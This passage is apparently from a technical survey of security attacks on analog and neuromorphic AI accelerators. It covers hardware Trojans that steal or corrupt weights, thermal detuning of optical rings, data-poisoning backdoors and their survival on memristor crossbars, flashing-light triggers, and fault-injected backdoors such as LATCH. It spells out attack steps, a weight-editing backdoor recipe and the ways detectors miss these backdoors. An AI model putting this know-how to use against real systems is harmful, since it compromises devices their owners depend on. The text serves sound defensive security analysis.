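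### A Trojan that helps to steal the weights

The Trojan that Wu and colleagues presented at the DATE conference in 2023 physically changes the circuit to let an attacker steal the trained weights, which can take weeks of computing and a lot of labelled data to produce. Ordinary users still get the right answers.

The attacker reads the weights from the chip's power consumption. This is difficult on an unmodified chip because many ADCs work at once and each receives the summed current of a whole column. The Trojan lets the attacker switch off every ADC except one. The attacker then sends an image with a single active pixel, which puts a voltage on only one row. The column's summed current is then the current of one cell, $V_iG_{ij}$, which the one working ADC converts.

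The ADC in this design turns current into spikes the same way as the analog neurons described earlier, so a cell with twice the conductance ideally makes the ADC spike twice as often. The ADCs use more than 80% of the system's power, which makes their spikes easier to find in a measurement of the whole chip.

The trigger is a small logic circuit connected to the wires that carry pixel values into the array. When certain pixels match an activation code, the circuit flips a one-bit memory, which keeps the Trojan on until the same code arrives again. The payload is a switch at each ADC that leads the column's current away before it reaches the converter. The attack then goes as follows:

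1. The attacker works through the currents that the ADC can distinguish and builds a library of the power trace for each.
2. Images with activation codes switch off all the ADCs except the chosen one.
3. The attacker sends a single-pixel image and records the power with an oscilloscope, preferably at 10 billion samples per second or more.
4. A Fourier transform splits the recording into its frequencies, and the closest match in the library gives the current and so the weight.
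5. The same codes switch the other ADCs back on, and the attacker moves to the next one.

The attacker has to know the number and size of the network's layers, which is realistic for products that use a published network design. The person who inserts the Trojan doesn't have to be the one who uses it, since an insider could publish the codes. Having a trusted company load the weights doesn't help, because the Trojan is in the chip.

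#### How much the attacker recovered

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on a digit classifier that was about 93% accurate. The classifier had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. This gives it 41,000 weights, so reading one cell at a time takes about 41,000 measurements. They simulated the ADC and the Trojan at the transistor level, and included noise and variations in manufacture, voltage and temperature.

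The attack reportedly recovers more than 90% of the weights with each of four kinds of memory, but this depends on the ADC's resolution. With ferroelectric memory, adding two bits of resolution raised recovery from 64.1% to 97.1%. With a silver-based resistive memory, the same change raised it from 94.4% to 97.8%. The missing weights belong to cells that pass too little current to make the ADC spike, and the attacker assigns them the lowest conductance.

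The copies still worked well because neural networks tolerate small random errors. With a 5-bit ADC, the copy's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's for all four memories, and some copies were more accurate than the original.

A real attack would probably be harder than the simulation. The attacker controls only the image, so measuring a cell in the second layer also requires exactly one first-layer neuron to be active, which the Trojan could presumably arrange by silencing the others. Wu and colleagues also say their 4,096-point frequency transform has a resolution of about 250 kilohertz. But 4,096 samples taken 100 picoseconds apart last 0.41 microseconds and can separate only frequencies about 2.4 megahertz apart. Unless the recordings were longer, similar weights would be harder to tell apart than the paper suggests.

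#### Whether the Trojan stays hidden

According to the slides, the Trojan increases the area by 0.28% to 0.87%. The larger versions would exceed the 0.5% limit that the paper sets for escaping detection. Each ADC needs its own payload, which takes up a fixed area, while the trigger grows with the length of the activation code. With the payload inactive, the signal-to-noise ratio of the chip's power trace changed by less than 1.75 decibels.

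Accidental activation looks like a more serious weakness. The paper reports that a Trojan with a code of 50 to 75 bits switched on by accident once in 1,000 random test patterns, while the slides give a rate well below one in 10,000. If every pixel were an independent coin toss, a 50-bit code would match only once in about $10^{15}$ patterns, so the test patterns were presumably much more alike than independent random patterns would be, as real images are.

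Even one accidental trigger per 10,000 images is a lot for a product in daily use. A camera that classifies ten images per second would set off a Trojan about every 17 minutes. The one-bit memory would then keep a neuron silent until the code appeared again or, probably, until the device restarted. The attacker could make accidents rarer by using pixels that rarely light up together or longer codes, though longer codes take up more chip area.

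### Silencing neurons to cause wrong answers

An attacker who can isolate a weight with a switch to steal it could also use that switch to sabotage the network, because a neuron that receives no current contributes nothing to the output. Rajamanikkam (2019), in *Understanding Security Threats of Emerging Computing Architectures and Mitigating Performance Bottlenecks*, simulated two Trojans that do this in chips with spiking neurons and memristor crossbars.

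One Trojan attacks the neurons directly. It sits in the control loop that keeps each neuron's firing rate within its normal range when, for example, the temperature changes, and it scales the neuron's input currents wrongly. A small change to the neuron circuit also alters the refractory period, the pause after a spike during which the neuron cannot fire again. The Trojan can make neurons misfire or silence them.

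The other Trojan sits in the on-chip network that carries spikes between cores. It identifies the pairs of neurons that communicate most often and drops or delays their messages.

Rajamanikkam tested both on networks that learn to recognize handwritten digits from the timing of spikes. These networks strengthen a connection when the input neuron fires shortly before the output neuron, so missing or late spikes leave them with the wrong weights.

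| Output neurons | Accuracy without attack | Neurons suppressed | Messages suppressed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 74.02% | 50.22% | 39.92% |
| 50 | 78.13% | 54.17% | 42.30% |
| 100 | 83.79% | 58.04% | 43.30% |
| 300 | 87.39% | 59.88% | 46.37% |

As the network grew, the accuracy loss from suppressed neurons rose from 24 to 28 percentage points, and the loss from suppressed messages rose from 34 to 41. A third attack, which exploits stray currents in the crossbar and needs no Trojan, by contrast did less damage to larger networks. Suppressing neurons mainly affected recognition of the digits 4, 5, 8 and 9, so average accuracy would understate the harm to someone who depends on those digits.

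These simulations model the Trojans' effects but not their circuits, so they give little indication of how large a trigger would have to be or whether a test would find it. The damage also arises during learning, so the losses could be quite different on a chip that receives finished weights and never changes them, though it would still give wrong answers while the Trojan was active. Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025), in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack*, have since proposed a Trojan for spiking networks that the attacker activates through the input.

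A 30- or 40-point drop in accuracy would soon attract attention, so an attacker might prefer a Trojan that causes one particular error. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed one that makes a digit classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to a particular input. In networks with seven layers, they had to alter an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer, and ordinary test data did not reveal the change. The effect resembles that of a backdoor in the weights, but loading new weights would not remove the malicious circuit.

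### Detuning the rings of an optical accelerator

Some analog accelerators compute with light. A common way to store a weight in them is a microring resonator, a tiny loop of waveguide beside a straight one. Light passes from the straight waveguide into the ring if a whole number $m$ of its wavelengths fits around the loop:

$$m\lambda_0=nL$$

Here $L$ is the ring's circumference and $n$ is its effective refractive index, which measures how much the material slows the light. An ideal ring removes all the light from the straight waveguide at the resonant wavelength $\lambda_0$ and almost none at wavelengths far from $\lambda_0$.

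A chip sets a weight by tuning the ring slightly away from the wavelength of its input. If the gap between the two is $d$ and the resonance has a width of $\Delta$, the fraction of light that stays in the straight waveguide is roughly

$$T=1-\frac{1}{1+(2d/\Delta)^2}$$

With a width of 0.2 nanometres and a gap of 0.1 nanometres, half of the light passes, so the ring stores a weight of 0.5. The brightness of light at a separate wavelength represents each input, and each wavelength has its own ring. A photodetector then converts all the light into one current, as *Design Automation of Photonic Resonator Weights* describes. This adds up the products of inputs and weights, as a column wire does in a crossbar.

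Heat changes the refractive index and moves the resonance. Chips use this effect to tune their rings, and a Trojan can misuse it. In silicon, the resonance typically moves by 0.08 nanometres per kelvin. At that rate, 1.25 K of unwanted heat could move the resonance away from the input's wavelength, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres and raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A shift of the same size towards that wavelength would reduce the weight to zero. PHANTOM's simulated attack on ReRAM had to heat the victim's tiles by more than 30 K to do serious damage.

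More heat can make the ring weaken the wrong signal, because a rise of 10 K shifts its resonance by 0.8 nanometres, which may be enough to reach the wavelength of another input. Chips can correct for outside heat by constantly readjusting their rings, but a Trojan could be in the circuit that makes the adjustments. It could detune a single ring with a wrong voltage, or turn up a heater and disturb the neighbouring rings too.

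In *SafeLight*, Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha (2024) studied Trojans that tamper with the microrings of an optical accelerator for image classifiers. With only 10% of the rings under attack, the largest losses of accuracy ranged from 7.49% to 80.46% depending on the network, so a test on one network is a poor guide to the risk for another. Afifi and colleagues also propose ways to make the accelerator more robust. In the abstract, they describe the best of these as effective at recovering accuracy but give no figure.

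*PrometheusFree* (2024) reports measurements in which injected heat let an attacker tamper with every element of the matrix that an optical chip multiplies by. This is some physical evidence that heat can corrupt the chip's weights. The heat came from outside and involved no Trojan, so the measurements don't show that someone could hide the heat source in the chip's design.

### Why manufacturing variation can hide a Trojan

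A dormant Trojan still uses a little power and slows some signals slightly, so a tester can look for chips that differ from the rest. But clean chips also differ from one another. Suppose a Trojan increases a chip's idle power by 0.5%, while the idle power of clean chips varies with a standard deviation of 5%. A test that rejects every chip more than two standard deviations above the clean average would be almost useless, because it would reject 2.3% of the clean chips and only 2.9% of the infected ones.

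Averaging over many chips helps reveal a Trojan that all of them contain. The average of 900 chips varies by only $5\%/\sqrt{900}=0.17\%$, so a shift of 0.5% would stand out clearly. But to notice the shift, the tester must know the average for clean chips, and if the factory adds the Trojan to every chip, there are no clean ones to measure. A simulation could replace them only if its error were well below 0.5%.

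Comparing parts of the same chip avoids some of this problem, because the parts share much of the variation. An ADC with a payload might differ from one without. This comparison would work badly against the Trojan by Wu and colleagues, which has a payload at every ADC.

Analog circuits also make Trojans harder to detect, because a Trojan whose effect stays within the chip's normal error looks like ordinary imprecision. Lillis and colleagues describe earlier work on approximate computing, which accepts small errors to save energy. That work identified such errors as a way to hide malicious behaviour and called for new measures to separate harmless errors from malicious ones. Sorrentino and colleagues likewise warn that the variability and drift of memristors can affect how well defences work.

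Variations in manufacture and temperature alone can also reduce an optical network's accuracy by up to 70%, according to earlier studies cited in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks* (2023). An owner could therefore easily mistake a chip with a few deliberately detuned rings for a badly made one.

### What inspection and testing can find

The design code is the easiest place to look for a Trojan. The detection tool FANCI searches it for wires that almost never affect the output, as a dormant trigger would. Wu and colleagues accept that such a tool could catch their Trojan if the attacker put it in the code, but a Trojan added to the layout or at the factory never appears there. They argue that their Trojan would evade tools like FANCI, but they could not test this properly because the tools are not open source. Ready-made blocks are also hard to inspect because,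 as Rajamanikkam explains, suppliers often deliver them as black boxes to protect their designs. This rules out many methods that examine individual logic gates.

Rajamanikkam describes a layout method called BISA that seems well suited to this Trojan. Designers normally fill a chip's empty spaces with cells that do nothing. BISA fills them with working logic cells that produce a known digital signature when tested, so an attacker who removes some of them to make room for a Trojan changes the signature. It is less clear how well BISA would work around sensitive analog circuits, where designers may not want extra logic. Wu and colleagues also consider masking the layout, but expect it to add about 10% to power and area.

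After manufacture, testers can look for Trojans by measuring heat and power across the chip or delays along its signal paths. Rajamanikkam cites studies that detected small Trojans with these methods, but none of the studies involved analog accelerators. Variation is a problem for all these measurements.

Functional testing, which runs inputs and checks the answers, can detect a Trojan only if an input triggers it. With random pixels, a tester trying a million patterns per second would need about 36 years to try $2^{50}$ of them. Realistic images may trigger a Trojan much sooner. If the accidental activation rate of one in 1,000 is right, a few thousand images would probably set off one of the Trojans. The tester would also have to notice the effect, and one silent neuron among 100 might hardly change the accuracy. Checking each neuron's output separately would reveal the silent neuron far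 more reliably than counting wrong answers.

Designers can also make a Trojan less useful without finding it. An ADC with only four or eight steps would keep an attacker from recovering most of the weights, but Wu and colleagues warn that this would also prevent the chip from running larger networks.

Optical accelerators may need their own security methods. Göhring de Magalhães, Nikdast and Nicolescu argue in *SerIOS* that existing hardware security does not adequately cover the weaknesses that arise when optical and electronic circuits share a system. One option is to check for tampering while the chip runs. SecONN, the framework presented in *PrometheusFree*, caught an average of 88.7% of the wrong predictions caused by heat attacks. But SecONN is designed to detect heat from outside, and a Trojan that detunes rings by voltage might produce a different pattern of errors.

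## Poisoned training data and analog hardware

A hardware Trojan requires access to a chip's design or manufacture, but an attacker who poisons training data may only need to add images to a public collection. Training builds the attack into the network's weights, which the owner then programs onto the chip. The poisoned examples can lower the network's overall accuracy or plant a backdoor.

### What poisoned examples teach a network

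Suppose a developer trains a road-sign classifier on 10,000 images. An attacker who wants to lower its accuracy could randomly change 1,000 of the labels. The network then learns partly from wrong answers and makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. The developer will probably notice, because a test on correctly labelled images would show the drop in accuracy.

A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker adds 100 images of other signs, each with a small yellow square in one corner and the label "speed limit". The poisoning rate, the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones, is 1%. The two groups hardly conflict during training because no clean image contains the square. The network can learn to read signs correctly and to answer "speed limit" whenever the square appears.

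Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's label, leaving out images that already belong to that class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ordinary images, 100 of which show speed limit signs. If the network classifies 930 of the 1,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. The tester then adds the square to the 900 images that don't show speed limit signs. If the network labels 873 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 97%.

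An unpoisoned network might reach 93.5% clean accuracy and make that mistake on 9 of the 900 images, or 1%. A developer who checks only clean accuracy sees a drop of half a percentage point, which could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

*Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) calls this a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep their correct labels, so someone who compares images with labels finds nothing wrong.

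### Programming a poisoned network onto a crossbar

No published study appears to have measured the attack success rate of a backdoored network on a real or simulated analog crossbar. For now, any estimate of the risk has to rely on evidence from digital networks and on the ordinary accuracy of analog chips.

Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*. They trained ordinary networks on poisoned images and converted them into spiking networks. The conversion keeps the network's structure, rescales the weights and replaces each neuron with one whose spike rate approximates the original output. In some cases more than 99% of the backdoor survived.

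Programming a network onto a crossbar also keeps its structure and rescales its weights, so this result suggests that a backdoor can survive the transfer. But the conversion happened in software, without the errors of physical cells. The researchers also used the poisoned data to set the spiking neurons' thresholds, whereas a chip's owner would more likely calibrate it with clean data. If the trigger then caused unusually large column currents, they could exceed the ADC's range and be clipped, which might weaken the backdoor.

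A one-layer network illustrates what the analog errors could do. For an ordinary image with 100 fully bright pixels, the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the correct label is −3, so the network chooses the correct label. A trigger of nine bright pixels, each with a weight of 0.5 in favour of the attacker's label, adds 4.5 and raises the difference to 1.5, so the network chooses the attacker's label. A trigger of 16 such pixels raises the difference to 5.

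| Hardware effect | Ordinary image | With 9-pixel trigger | With 16-pixel trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Trigger weights rounded to multiples of 0.4 | −3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Trigger weights rounded to multiples of 0.3 | −3 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Random weight errors, standard deviation 0.1 | −3 ± 1.00 | 1.5 ± 1.04 | 5 ± 1.08 |
| All weights lose 10% | −2.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary weights lose 20%, trigger weights 5% | −2.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

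#### Quantisation

Quantisation, or rounding each weight to a level the cells can store, can weaken or strengthen the backdoor. The effect is large in the example because the trigger weights are equal and all round in the same direction. In a real network they would differ, and much of the rounding error would cancel. An attacker who controlled training and knew the chip's levels could try to choose weights whose rounding strengthens the backdoor. The studies of analog hardware discussed here don't test either possibility.

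#### Programming error

Random programming errors mostly affect backdoors that have a small margin. In the example, the nine-pixel trigger would fail on about one chip in 13, while the ordinary image would get the wrong label on only about one chip in 740. The 16-pixel trigger would almost never fail. A 100% attack success rate in software doesn't show how large the margin is, so it can't be used to predict how well the backdoor would survive programming.

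There is some indirect evidence that a backdoor would survive. On the phase-change chip tested by Lammie and colleagues, all hardware errors together lowered an image classifier's accuracy by only about four percentage points. Most of what the network had learned survived, and a network learns a backdoor in the same way. But they did not test a backdoor.

#### Noise during computation

A programming error stays the same until someone rewrites the cell, but read noise changes with every computation. If read noise had the size given in the table, the nine-pixel trigger would fail about once in 13 attempts on every chip. The attacker could show the trigger again, and the chance of two failures in a row would be about 0.6%.

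Training on the poisoned set with simulated noise may make the backdoor more reliable. If the developer instead downloads a backdoored network and retrains it on clean images with noise, the backdoor may weaken. In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found that retraining on clean data could greatly reduce the attack success rate in digital spiking networks, although some backdoors survived.

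#### Drift

If every weight shrinks by the same fraction, the ordinary evidence and the trigger's evidence shrink together and the backdoor still works. Uneven drift could help or hurt the attacker. In the last row of the table, the weights that recognise the sign fade faster than the trigger weights, which makes the backdoor stronger. That row is only arithmetic, and no measurement shows that the two groups of cells would drift differently.

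Analog errors can help an attacker as well as hinder one. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* studies a different attack, which reconstructs typical training inputs from a finished model. In its simulations, noise in the weights made the reconstructions worse, but shifts in the neurons' thresholds made them up to 51.8% more similar to the original images.

#### Finding and repairing it on the chip

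Ordinary tests may not use the cells that recognise the trigger. If the trigger pixels are dark in all the test images, their rows carry no voltage, so the first-layer cells on those rows add nothing to any column and the tests give no information about them.

A backdoor discovered after sale could also be expensive to remove. Joksas and colleagues point out that programming memristors often requires specialised hardware, so it may be impossible to send new weights to devices in use. The manufacturer might have to recall them.

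### Chips that learn in place

Some analog chips can adjust their own weights, which would let a medical sensor, for example, adapt to its user without sending private data elsewhere. On such a chip, poisoned examples would directly change the memory cells that store the weights. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of learning on hafnium-oxide memristors in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, but they did not test any attack.

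The task was to recognise four species of bear. A pretrained network, fixed and running in software, reduced each photograph to 32 numbers. One or two layers of memristors then learned to classify those numbers.

#### How the array writes an update

Each weight is proportional to the difference between two conductances, $G^+-G^-$. After each batch of examples, software computes a gradient $g$, which measures how the loss would change if the weight increased. The system compares $g$ with a threshold $\tau$:

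1. If $g$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, neither cell changes.
2. If $g$ is above $\tau$, the weight should fall, so the first cell gets one short pulse that lowers $G^+$.
3. If $g$ is below $-\tau$, the weight should rise, so the second cell gets one short pulse that lowers $G^-$.

The pulse is below 1 volt and dissolves a little of the cell's filament, so conductance can only decrease during learning. The size of each decrease varies randomly. Conventional write-verify programming uses 460 times as much energy as this method.

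The two-layer networks reached about 90% accuracy with arrays of up to 8,064 memristors. The memristors stored the weights and received every update, while software did the multiplications and computed the gradients. In a separate one-layer experiment, the chip also did the multiplications, and accuracy averaged 69.5%. Learning in real memristors is thus well demonstrated, but these chips did not yet learn entirely on their own.

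#### What poisoned updates would leave behind

A wrong update from a poisoned example would probably last as long as a correct one, and restarting the device would not remove it. The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month. In a separate test of 3,456 cells, 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens after 90 days.

Further learning could correct the weight without restoring the range the cells had lost. Suppose both cells of a pair start at 80 microsiemens and each pulse lowers one cell by 0.1. If poisoned examples cause 100 pulses on the second cell, it falls to 70, and the difference between the cells rises from 0 to 10. Clean examples can bring the difference back to 0 only by lowering the first cell to 70 as well, which leaves each cell with 10 microsiemens less range.

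If the cells remain usable down to 16 microsiemens, the lowest conductance in the retention test, the pair can take at most 1,280 such pulses. The attack and its repair have used 200 of them, about 16%. Opposite updates here go to different cells and both use up range, whereas in the WriteHammer simulations opposite pulses went to the same cell and nearly cancelled.

An attacker might exploit this without changing the network's answers much, for example by repeatedly supplying the same image with two contradictory labels. In a simple two-class network that gives each label a probability of 50%, an input of 1 produces a gradient of 0.5 with one label and −0.5 with the other. If $\tau$ is 0.1, both examples cause a pulse. The weight hardly moves on average, but the conductances keep falling. The attack fails if both examples are in the same batch, because their gradients cancel before the comparison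 with $\tau$. A device that learned from one example at a time would not have this protection.

When the cells run out of range, the chip has to return them to high conductance, which needs a stronger write and erases the stored weight unless the chip saves it first. In an endurance test, Renaudineau and colleagues reset four cells this way every 5,000 pulses, and the cells still responded well when the test ended after 1.5 million pulses. At one pulse per second, an attacker would use up the 5,000 pulses between resets in 83 minutes but would need more than 17 days to reach 1.5 million. Loss of range and repeated resets therefore look like a more immediate problem than permanent wear.

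#### What would limit the attacker

A poisoned example cannot cause more than one pulse per cell in each batch, however large its gradient. In a large batch, a few poisoned examples may not push the average gradient past the threshold. However, wrong labels tend to produce large gradients, because they differ from the network's predictions.

In the bear experiment, planting a backdoor would be harder than lowering accuracy. The memristor layers receive only 32 numbers per photograph, and the fixed network that produces them was not trained to respond to a trigger, so a small yellow square might barely change those numbers. The attacker would need a more conspicuous trigger or would have to poison the fixed network too.

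The attacker also needs some control over the labels, perhaps by posing as a user who corrects the device's mistakes. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an analysis by Nazari and colleagues that lists malicious training samples among the threats to spiking chips that learn in place. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* covers supply-voltage faults during learning, the other route described earlier. Nobody appears to have tried poisoning a physical memristor array as it learns.

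### Backdoors in spiking networks

Researchers have tested backdoors much more thoroughly in spiking networks that run in software. Many of these networks process data from event cameras. Each pixel of an event camera reports only rises and falls in its brightness, whereas an ordinary camera takes complete pictures at fixed intervals. Software usually groups these reports into a short series of frames. In each frame, a pixel can record a rise, a fall, both or neither, so it has only four possible values.

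Abad and colleagues divided each recording into 16 frames and tested several triggers. A static trigger is a square in the same place in every frame, and a moving trigger shifts by two pixels per frame. The table gives results for successful attacks on four event datasets.

| Data | Clean accuracy, static | Attack success, static | Clean accuracy, moving | Attack success, moving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
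| N-MNIST, digits | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, objects | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture, hand gestures | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101, objects | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

Static triggers that covered 1% of the image worked only on the digit dataset, and the harder datasets usually needed triggers that covered about 10%. On the small gesture dataset, attacks that poisoned few examples also failed unless they used a larger trigger.

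Abad and colleagues also designed a dynamic trigger, in which a second spiking network generates a faint pattern that differs for every recording and frame. When 25 study participants had to pick the altered image out of four, only 4% found a faint version of this trigger. But the generator and the classifier have to learn together, so the attacker must run the training; adding examples to a data set is not enough.

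Jin and colleagues extended the tests to deeper spiking networks and three training methods, and found all three methods vulnerable. Earlier work had suggested that spiking networks resist adversarial inputs better than ordinary networks do, but Jin and colleagues found no comparable protection against backdoors.

#### Triggers made with real light

A digital trigger can be hard to reproduce in front of an event camera. Under a steady light, the pixels register the change once and then stop producing events, so the square doesn't appear in every frame. Riaño and colleagues solved this with a flashing light, which gives the pixels time to adapt between flashes.

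They first tested the idea digitally on the gesture data, with 10% poisoning. A trigger that filled the whole image for one frame at the start of the recording worked 19.33% of the time. Two of these flashes separated by a clean frame worked every time. Since a recording has 16 frames and lasts about six seconds, this trigger takes just over one second. Smaller triggers were unreliable. One that covered 10% of the image for six consecutive frames worked 63% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between three training runs.

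The timing of the trigger also mattered. A single full-image flash in the last part of the recording worked 11% of the time, while five separated flashes there worked every time. Riaño and colleagues suggest that a late trigger leaves the neurons too little time to build up the charge needed to spike, but they have not confirmed this.

They then trained a network with digital triggers only and recorded new gestures with a real event camera while flashing a light at it. The attack worked with a household flashlight and a red laser pointer, and the best attacks succeeded every time. The flashlight had to be 20 centimetres from the camera because its beam spread out too much at longer distances. The laser pointer worked from various positions and distances, which makes it the more realistic threat to a car or a robot. Only the light and the camera were physical, so the experiment did not test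 a backdoor stored in analog cells.

#### Shared learning and sudden collapse

Devices that learn in place may also pool what they learn, which is called federated learning. Riaño et al. and Sorrentino et al. both describe Spikewhisper, an attack in which several malicious participants each insert a small part of the trigger at a different moment of the recording. The attack is harder to detect because no single participant's data contains the whole trigger.

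Spiking networks may be unusually sensitive to poisoning that lowers accuracy. Zhang, Hu and Min (2026), in *Robustify Spiking Neural Networks via Dominant Singular Deflation under Heterogeneous Training Vulnerability*, report that a spiking network trained with a common method can collapse after one training step on slightly different data. The data need not be malicious, so this could also happen by accident in a device that learns from changing surroundings. A chip with the update rule of Renaudineau and colleagues might be safer, because one training step can change each cell by only one small pulse. This has not been tested, because the bear classifiers were not spiking networks.

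Sorrentino and colleagues find that most security studies of spiking networks rely on software and a few standard data sets, and they call for tests of whether attacks transfer to deployed neuromorphic systems. Such tests would need to cover the neurons as well as the stored weights, because *BadSNN* (2026) describes backdoors that work through the spiking neurons. The behaviour of those neurons can also depend on the supply voltage on an analog chip.

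## Backdoors triggered by the hardware instead of the input

The backdoors described so far respond to something in the input, such as a yellow square or a flashing light. An attacker can also train a network to misclassify an unaltered image when a physical disturbance causes a fault in the chip. In a related attack, tiny numerical differences between two types of processor determine whether the network gives a wrong answer, so nobody has to disturb the chip. Researchers have tested both attacks only on digital hardware.

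### Training a network to respond to a fault

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (July 2026) describes an attack called LATCH. The trigger is one altered value in a feature map, the set of numbers a convolutional layer passes to the next layer. A feature map has several channels, and each channel holds one value for each position in the image.

The researchers chose class 7 as the target and poisoned 10% of the training examples. For a poisoned example, the training program runs the network up to the chosen layer, overwrites one element of the feature map with a fixed high value and continues from there. It also changes the example's label to 7. If $g$ stands for the layers up to the feature map and $h$ for the rest, training minimises

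$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(h(g(x)_{k\to v}),\,7\big)$$

where $k\to v$ means that element $k$ takes the value $v$. The network learns to classify clean images correctly and to answer 7 whenever that element is high. The researchers then convert the network to 8-bit numbers, in which the trigger value becomes 127, the highest possible.

They describe this as data poisoning, but someone who only contributes images could not carry out the attack, because the overwriting happens inside the training program. The attacker would have to control the training or supply the finished model. Contributing images would be enough only for a simpler variant, in which the trigger is a pixel of the input.

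#### Editing the weights without data

A second version of the attack needs no data or training. The attacker edits a finished network's weights to build a path from one element of the second layer's feature map to the output:

1. In 16 channels of the third layer, the attacker sets every weight to zero except one, which multiplies the trigger element's channel by 127.
2. One neuron in the following layer adds up the matching elements of those 16 channels, each with a weight of 127, and ignores everything else.
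3. In the output layer, that neuron has a weight of +127 for class 7 and −127 for every other class.

The software divides each layer's sums by 512 to keep them within 8 bits. The trigger element is normally zero, so the path carries nothing. If a fault sets it to 127, each of the 16 channels receives $127\times127/512\approx31$. The neuron then receives $16\times31\times127/512\approx123$, which adds about 30 to the score of class 7 and subtracts about 30 from the others. (This calculation leaves out constants and any pooling between layers.) Class 7 therefore gains about 60 relative to every other class, which usually outweighs the score differences due to the image.

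The table shows how well the backdoors worked on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs when software inserted the trigger value.

| Images | Trigger | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Input pixel | Training | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | First-layer feature map | Training | 99.4% | 100% |
| MNIST | Second-layer feature map | Training | 99.4% | 100% |
| MNIST | Second-layer feature map | Weight edit | 97.4% | 99.2% |
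| CIFAR-10 | Input pixel | Training | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-layer feature map | Training | 83.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Second-layer feature map | Training | 84.4% | 100% |

The edited network is two points less accurate than the trained ones, perhaps because the edit takes over channels that the network was using. On CIFAR-10, the pixel version used a smaller network, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that a pixel trigger does more harm. The paper reports success rates from a sample of 100 images, but 100 images cannot produce a rate of 99.7%, so the sample was probably larger.

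### Supplying the value with a physical fault

The researchers then triggered the backdoors on microcontrollers with an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor common in embedded equipment. On one board, a coil just above the chip emitted short electromagnetic pulses. On another, they briefly shorted the supply voltage to ground.

The researchers first measured what each fault did to the data and then built a backdoor to match. For example, a pulse during one multiply-and-add instruction repeatedly left the value 127 in the feature map. A simulation that skipped this instruction also produced 127, while skipping the instruction before or after it did not. A single fault of this kind didn't lower the accuracy of a normal network, so the wrong answers come from the backdoor and not from the fault alone.

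The fault success rate is the share of all attempts that produce the intended value. The attack success rate on the device is calculated only from those successful faults, and it was 100% in every test.

| Target of the fault | Success of electromagnetic pulses | Success of voltage glitches |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| MNIST, first-layer feature map | 20.2% | 99.9% |
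| MNIST, second-layer feature map | 17.8% | 100% |
| MNIST, one instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, second-layer feature map | 5.8% | 100% |

At 13% per attempt, an attacker has about a 75% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and the measured figure was 76%. At 5.8%, the chance falls to 45%. That may be enough against a face-recognition lock that allows repeated attempts, but it would be less useful against a car that classifies the same road sign in many successive camera frames, because each fault affects only one frame.

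The laboratory set-up made all these faults easier to cause. The researchers had added code that signals when the target operation starts, whereas a real attacker would have to infer the timing from the chip's power use or emissions. The board used for the voltage glitches also ran at less than a quarter of the other board's speed, which probably made it easier to hit the right operation.

### Why inspecting inputs misses the trigger

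Most backdoor detectors look for a trigger in the input. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with several clean ones. The network's predictions then vary for an ordinary image, but an image with a trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. Under LATCH, the image has no trigger, so blending it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes the network assign every image to that class. A class that needs an unusually small change probably has a backdoor. This can expose LATCH only if a small input change also pushes the trigger element to a high value, which is easier in the first layer, where each element depends on a few nearby pixels, than in later layers.

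The researchers also tried Activation Clustering, which looks for poisoned examples by grouping the network's internal activity, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons. Detection became harder as the trigger moved deeper into the network:

| Trigger | Detectors that caught it, MNIST | Detectors that caught it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input pixel | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First-layer feature map | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
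| Second-layer feature map | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

An adapted version of STRIP that injected the fault during its tests detected the backdoor almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly every clean image, because the fault makes the network output 7 whatever the image shows.

Testing the model once before installation might work better. A buyer could set each feature-map element to 127 in turn and check whether several different images receive the same label. A map with 24 channels of 14 by 14 positions has 4,704 elements, so this would be quick for a small network. The researchers did not try this test, which would miss a backdoor that needs two simultaneous faults.

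The device can also check its own calculations. The researchers protected the code that copies pixels by running each copy twice with different random numbers and comparing the results. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the error check and none produced the trigger value. Protecting a multiply-and-add the same way takes ten instructions instead of one, which would slow the network severely. Two well-timed faults could still defeat the protection.

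### Backdoors that depend on the type of processor

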